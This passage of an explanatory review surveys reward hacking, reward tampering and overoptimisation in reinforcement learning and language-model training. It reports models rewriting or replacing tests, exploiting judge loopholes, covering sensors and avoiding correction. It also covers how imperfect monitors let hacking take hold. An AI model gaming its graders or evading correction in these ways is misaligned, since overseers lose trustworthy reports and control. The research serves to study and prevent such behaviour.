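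A better judge could not fix flaws in the rubric itself. Gupta and Joshi report that judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, but judges without it preferred the original model's on 78.4% of prompts. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Most of the criteria rewarded answers for including something, so adding more criteria of that kind would not have helped.

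In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) left out a random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step. When they kept all the criteria, the training judge's score for medical answers climbed to 72%, while a stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and then fell. Dropping about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training by 2 points on medical questions and 7 on science questions. This slowed the decline but did not stop it. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 16.4 points from its peak instead of 21.5.

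On average, dropout leaves the relative rewards of hacking and honest work about the same, so the incentive test would not predict a benefit. Yang and colleagues suggest that dropout works by making the reward less steady for answers that depend on a single criterion. Near-duplicate criteria weaken this effect. If three criteria state the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being left out, the requirement disappears only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which improved the results further.

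### A combined score is still one proxy

However many scorers designers use, training usually needs a single number. That makes the combined score another proxy reward, subject to a result by Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, from 2022. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected total reward of policy π under two reward functions. The pair is hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

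J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In other words, switching from one policy to the other can raise the proxy reward while making the true result worse.

Suppose a house has an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen that matter equally, but a robot's proxy reward counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, the proxy and the true objective form an unhackable pair, because the kitchen can at most cancel an advantage in the other two rooms. The pair becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Cleaning the attic half the time and nothing else then earns 0.5 on both measures, while always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic 40% of the time earns only 0.4 on the proxy but 1.4 on the true objective.

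The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues generalises this to environments with finitely many states and actions, where the reward at each step depends only on the current state and action. The theorem assumes that the set of possible policies contains an open set, which roughly means that some policy's action probabilities can all shift slightly without the policy leaving the set. Under these conditions, an unhackable pair of reward functions must rank all the policies in the set identically, unless one of the functions gives them all the same value.

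A simplified version of the argument uses mixtures of policies. Suppose the proxy and the true objective agree on which policies are best and worst, and a mixture follows the best policy some percentage of the time and the worst otherwise. Suppose also that a third policy ties with a 40% mixture on the proxy but with a 60% mixture on the true objective. A 50% mixture then beats the third policy on the proxy and loses to it on the true objective. Avoiding this requires the two percentages to match for every policy, which means the proxy and the true objective rank policies identically.

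Considering only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy does not help, because that set also contains an open set. But if the set of policies is finite, useful unhackable proxies always exist, as long as at least two of the policies behave differently.

Taking the average or minimum of the scorers' rewards at each step produces an ordinary reward function, so the theorem applies. Adding scorers can make the combined reward unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true objective does. The theorem doesn't directly cover taking the minimum of the scorers' expected totals, because that minimum may not be a sum of rewards for individual steps. It's also unclear whether the theorem covers every neural network, since a network may be able to represent too few policies to include an open set.

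A hackable proxy can still be useful. Under the definition, a single reversal makes a proxy hackable, however small it is and even if training would never reach the policies involved. Some reversals are also harmless, as when a dishwashing robot could solve climate change but would earn less reward for that than for washing dishes. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked, and they recommend restricting the available policies or limiting the optimisation.

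Combining rewards can reduce the performance lost to such limits. Coste and colleagues also penalised the policy for moving away from the starting model. With a single reward model, they needed a penalty weight of 0.2 to prevent overoptimisation, and performance suffered considerably. When they used the minimum or the variance penalty across five reward models, a weight of 0.01 was enough, with no notable loss of performance.

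## Training the reward model first and then fixing it

Capping and combining rewards do little if the agent can change how people score it. Suppose office staff rate the cleaning robot every day, and its reward function keeps learning from their ratings. The robot can raise its reward by cleaning better, but also by hiding messes from the staff or pestering them for high ratings. Amodei and colleagues consider such cases particularly worrying, because an agent whose reward depends on a human has an incentive to coerce or harm that person. They suggest reward pretraining as a possible defense.

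The designers first collect examples. These can be situations with a reward attached, such as photos of offices that people have scored for cleanliness. They can also be demonstrations of good work, and an algorithm then infers a reward function that would explain the demonstrations. A third option is comparisons, in which people say which of two behaviors they prefer.

The designers then fit a reward model to the examples. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long. If a person prefers clip A to clip B, and the model gives the clips total rewards of r(A) and r(B), the loss for that comparison is

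loss = −log [ e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) ].

The fraction is the model's estimate of the probability that the person prefers A. Training minimizes the sum of these losses over all comparisons. If the model scores A two points above B, it gives the person's choice a probability of 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores B two points above A, the loss is 2.13.

Training a reward model takes little human effort. Christiano and colleagues found that with 700 human comparisons, agents did nearly as well on simulated robotics tasks as agents trained on the true reward, and they used 900 comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do backflips. However, they kept collecting comparisons while the agent trained. In reward pretraining, designers stop collecting comparisons before the agent starts training, freeze the model and use its scores as the reward.

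### Tampering and exploiting errors

Once the designers freeze the reward model, the robot gains nothing by pestering the staff, because their ratings no longer affect its reward. But the model is still a program on a computer, and a capable agent might alter it. The model also still relies on images from a camera that the robot can cover.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of reward tampering. In the first, the agent changes the reward function, either directly or through the feedback that trains it. Pretraining blocks only the route through feedback. In the second, the agent leaves the function alone and gives it false information. For example, a self-driving car might stop driving after finding a bug that makes its GPS report that it has arrived.

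An agent can also exploit an error in the reward model without tampering with anything. Suppose the reward model has learned from photos of tidy offices that bare desks are clean desks. The robot can then earn a high reward by throwing away everyone's papers, even though the program is intact and the camera shows the room as it is.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) makes a similar distinction between language models that overwrite tests or scoring functions and those that exploit assumptions built into the checker about what counts as a correct answer. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) describe a case of the second kind, in which models had to infer a general rule from labelled examples. The models often just listed each example's label, and the checker accepted this because it checked only the labels.

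These problems need different remedies. Developers can make tampering harder by keeping the grader out of the agent's reach. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) proposes copying only the agent's expected outputs into a fresh workspace and grading them there. This protects the grader's files but doesn't correct errors in how it grades.

### Agents that judge plans by their current reward

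Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolation to work indefinitely, since a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defenses. They look instead for designs that give the agent no reason to tamper. One is current-reward-function optimisation, which they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work.

Let s_t be the state of the world at time t and θ_t the reward function in place at that time. An ordinary agent choosing an action at time k tries to maximise the sum of future rewards R(s_t; θ_t), so it benefits from replacing the reward function with one that gives higher rewards. A current-reward agent maximises the sum of R(s_t; θ_k) instead. It predicts what each plan would do to the world and scores the result with the reward function it has at time k.

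Suppose cleaning earns the robot 40 points, and it could rewrite its reward function to give 1,000 points for anything. An ordinary agent with this information would choose the rewrite. A current-reward agent uses its present function to score the rewrite. It cleans because the rewrite would leave the office dirty, which scores zero.

Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, tested this in a small grid world. The user wanted diamonds, but there were more rocks, and the agent could push a word that determined which of the two earned reward. An ordinary agent learned to push the word and collect rocks. The current-reward agent left the word alone and collected diamonds, which earned it less reward.

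In another version of the grid world, the reward function is wrong at first. It rewards rocks, and the user corrects it if the agent passes by. Everitt and colleagues show that the outcome depends on how the agent plans. If the agent foresees that a correction would change its later choices, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. An agent that plans as though it will always follow its current function has no reason to avoid the user, so the user corrects the function and the agent collects diamonds.

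The first kind of agent also protects a good reward function from accidents, which could suit a pretrained function that nobody intends to change, but it protects any mistakes in the function just as firmly. The second kind is safer if the designers may have made errors, though it too depends on assumptions. For example, if other parties can read the agent's reward function, the agent may want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

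Neither kind of agent has a general reason to avoid false inputs. If the current function scores camera images, a plan to cover the camera still gets the maximum score. Everitt and colleagues suggest scoring the agent's beliefs about the world instead, since a robot that covers its camera may still believe the floor is dirty. The reward function would then have to interpret those beliefs correctly, and the agent could exploit any misreading. Everitt and colleagues also say that their designs don't solve the problem of specifying a good reward function.

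The design is also easiest to apply to agents that plan with a model of the world. Most language-model training instead strengthens whatever behavior earned reward, including any successful tampering.

### Overoptimising a fixed model

A frozen reward model learns nothing about behaviors that appear after its training ends. Christiano and colleagues tested a reward predictor trained only on comparisons from the start of training. In the video game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, so its rallies repeated the same moves endlessly. Human error didn't cause this, because the comparisons came from the game's real score. An agent new to Pong loses many points and wins few, so the predictor had probably seen too little scoring to learn its value.

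Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the problem in language models. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they used most of these to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each smaller model and checked the results with the large one.

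The small model's score kept rising, while the reference score from the large model rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the optimised model's answers have moved from those of the starting model. The reference score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α reflects the early gains and β reflects the losses as optimisation continues. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting level at d = α/β. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the score climbs to 1.25 at d = 2.5 and returns to zero at d = 5. Gao and colleagues chose the form of this curve using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then held for samples of up to 60,000.

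Larger reward models and more data both reduced the damage, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did barely better than chance. A larger language model did not overoptimise more. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best reference scores at almost the same distance. However, Gao and colleagues warned that these models were too weak to manipulate a reward model, and that the paper's curves might not hold for models that could. Recent models, which often reason about how they will be scored, are closer to that case.

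How much would more data help? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit from a simplified model in which the quality of possible answers follows a normal distribution. If M is the number of comparisons, K the permitted KL divergence, σ the spread in quality and p the share of answers relevant to a given prompt, then

average gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

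Collecting more data before freezing the reward model helps, but slowly. With p = 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the data's part of this limit by only 38%. The formula also suggests stopping once K passes roughly log(pM), because further optimisation risks exploiting the reward model's errors. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons and a reference model of 70 billion parameters, a curve of this shape accounted for 97–99% of the variation in performance.

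### Fixed tests and AI judges

Automatic tests and AI judges are also fixed reward functions if nobody changes them during training. In one benchmark, researchers trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole like the one described under reward capping. The model could define its own test function. Before training, it hacked or tried to hack 0.09% of the time. It found the loophole in every training run, typically within 100 steps, and the trained models hacked 79% of the time. Writing the tests in advance didn't prevent this, because the model could replace them with its own.

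The researchers then tried several interventions, including a monitor that took away the 3-point reward for correctness when it caught a hack. A perfect monitor kept hacking close to zero, but with a monitor that was 90% accurate, hacking took over in one of three runs.

The incentive test helps explain this. A wrong answer in the right format earned 0.5 points, and passing the tests added 3. A hack therefore earned 0.5 if the monitor caught it and 3.5 if not, for an average of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8. If we ignore false alarms, an honest attempt that succeeds with probability s earns 0.5 + 3s on average, which is less than 0.8 when s is below 0.1, so hacking still earned a higher average reward on problems that the model could rarely solve.

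Penalties from a monitor that read the model's internal activations prevented hacking in every run, even though the monitor was right only about 80% of the time during training. Discarding the hacks that a monitor caught generally worked less well than penalising them. Each setting had only three runs, so small differences between methods mean little.

One advantage of a fixed grader is that developers can study its weaknesses before training starts. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) did this for AI judges of maths answers. Some judges accepted absurd responses, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". The researchers calculated each trick's "exposure" by multiplying how often the model produced it by how often the judge accepted it.

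In all 12 of the main runs where a model began exploiting the judge, the first trick to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. The trick the judge accepted most often came first in only six of those runs. This fits the formula in the first section, in which training strengthens a hack only if the model tries it and is rewarded for it. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where a successful trick often competes with few correct answers.

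Lyu and colleagues had to plant the tricks in the model's earlier training to see any of this, because the tricks were otherwise so rare that no exploitation appeared within 300 steps. A flawed grader can thus be harmless for a while. But *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) argues that the reward still favors a hack after it has been made harder to find. Blocking one trick can also let another take hold. When Lyu and colleagues blocked one trick in each of four runs, exposure correctly predicted which trick would take hold next in three of them.

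Audits like these need information from outside the training process. Moya and colleagues prove that the training record alone can't reveal a grader's mistakes. Suppose a grader accepts two kinds of answer and only one is right. If the other kind were right instead, the grader would give the same rewards and training would go the same way. A monitor that uses only this record can't distinguish the two cases, and it can't guarantee a reduction in wrong answers without also reducing the right ones. When the researchers checked whether some of the accepted answers were correct and used the results to adjust training, they reversed a decline in a language model's accuracy.

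The proof rules out a guarantee, but warning signs can still work in practice. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much seeing the grading criteria raised the probability a model assigned to certain answers. This gap shrank as the model learned in training to meet the criteria without seeing them. With a weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking around when quality peaked, as scored by a panel of stronger judges, while the weak judge's score kept rising. Developers could use the end of this shrinking as a signal to stop training before quality falls, without consulting the panel.

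### Updating the reward model

Christiano and colleagues concluded from their experiments that people should give feedback throughout training. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit. If developers divide the same total distance d into k rounds and train a new reward model for each, the final reference score rises by βd log k, assuming that α and β stay the same. Each doubling of the number of rounds therefore adds about 0.69βd.

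Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of RLHF with small language models. After each round, they collected new comparisons of the latest model's answers and retrained the reward model. Overoptimisation tended to decrease from round to round, and keeping the comparisons from all earlier rounds worked much better than using only the newest. But for most methods the gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

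Developers can also repair a frozen grader between training runs. *Gaia2* (2026) describes an agent that learned to fill its outputs with increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the AI judge and led it to accept wrong answers. The developers added a check on output style, and the hacking stopped. A policy of never changing the reward function would have ruled out this repair.

Wolf and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges, so the agent could not influence the judging. People are easier to mislead, and Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. The reward model in that case may have predicted the judges' preferences accurately. More comparisons from the same judges would have reinforced the mistake, but a second camera angle might have exposed it.

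Retraining in rounds doesn't avoid this problem. During a round, the reward model is fixed, so the agent earns nothing for influencing future judges. But if it stumbles on a trick that makes its work look better than it is, and the judges fall for it when they compare its answers, the next reward model will reward the trick. Deceptive habits can therefore build up over several rounds even if the agent never plans to deceive anyone. Freezing the reward model for good would keep both new tricks and corrections out of the data.

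Everitt and colleagues discuss a possible way around this trade-off, in which the agent treats feedback as evidence about what people want rather than as the reward itself. Under their assumptions, such an agent has no reason to corrupt the feedback, because misleading evidence would only make it worse at its task. It might still go too far in seeking information, for example by forcefully interrogating the user. It would also need an accurate model of how people's feedback relates to their wishes. The designers would have to specify that model, because the agent never observes the true reward and so can't learn the relationship from data.
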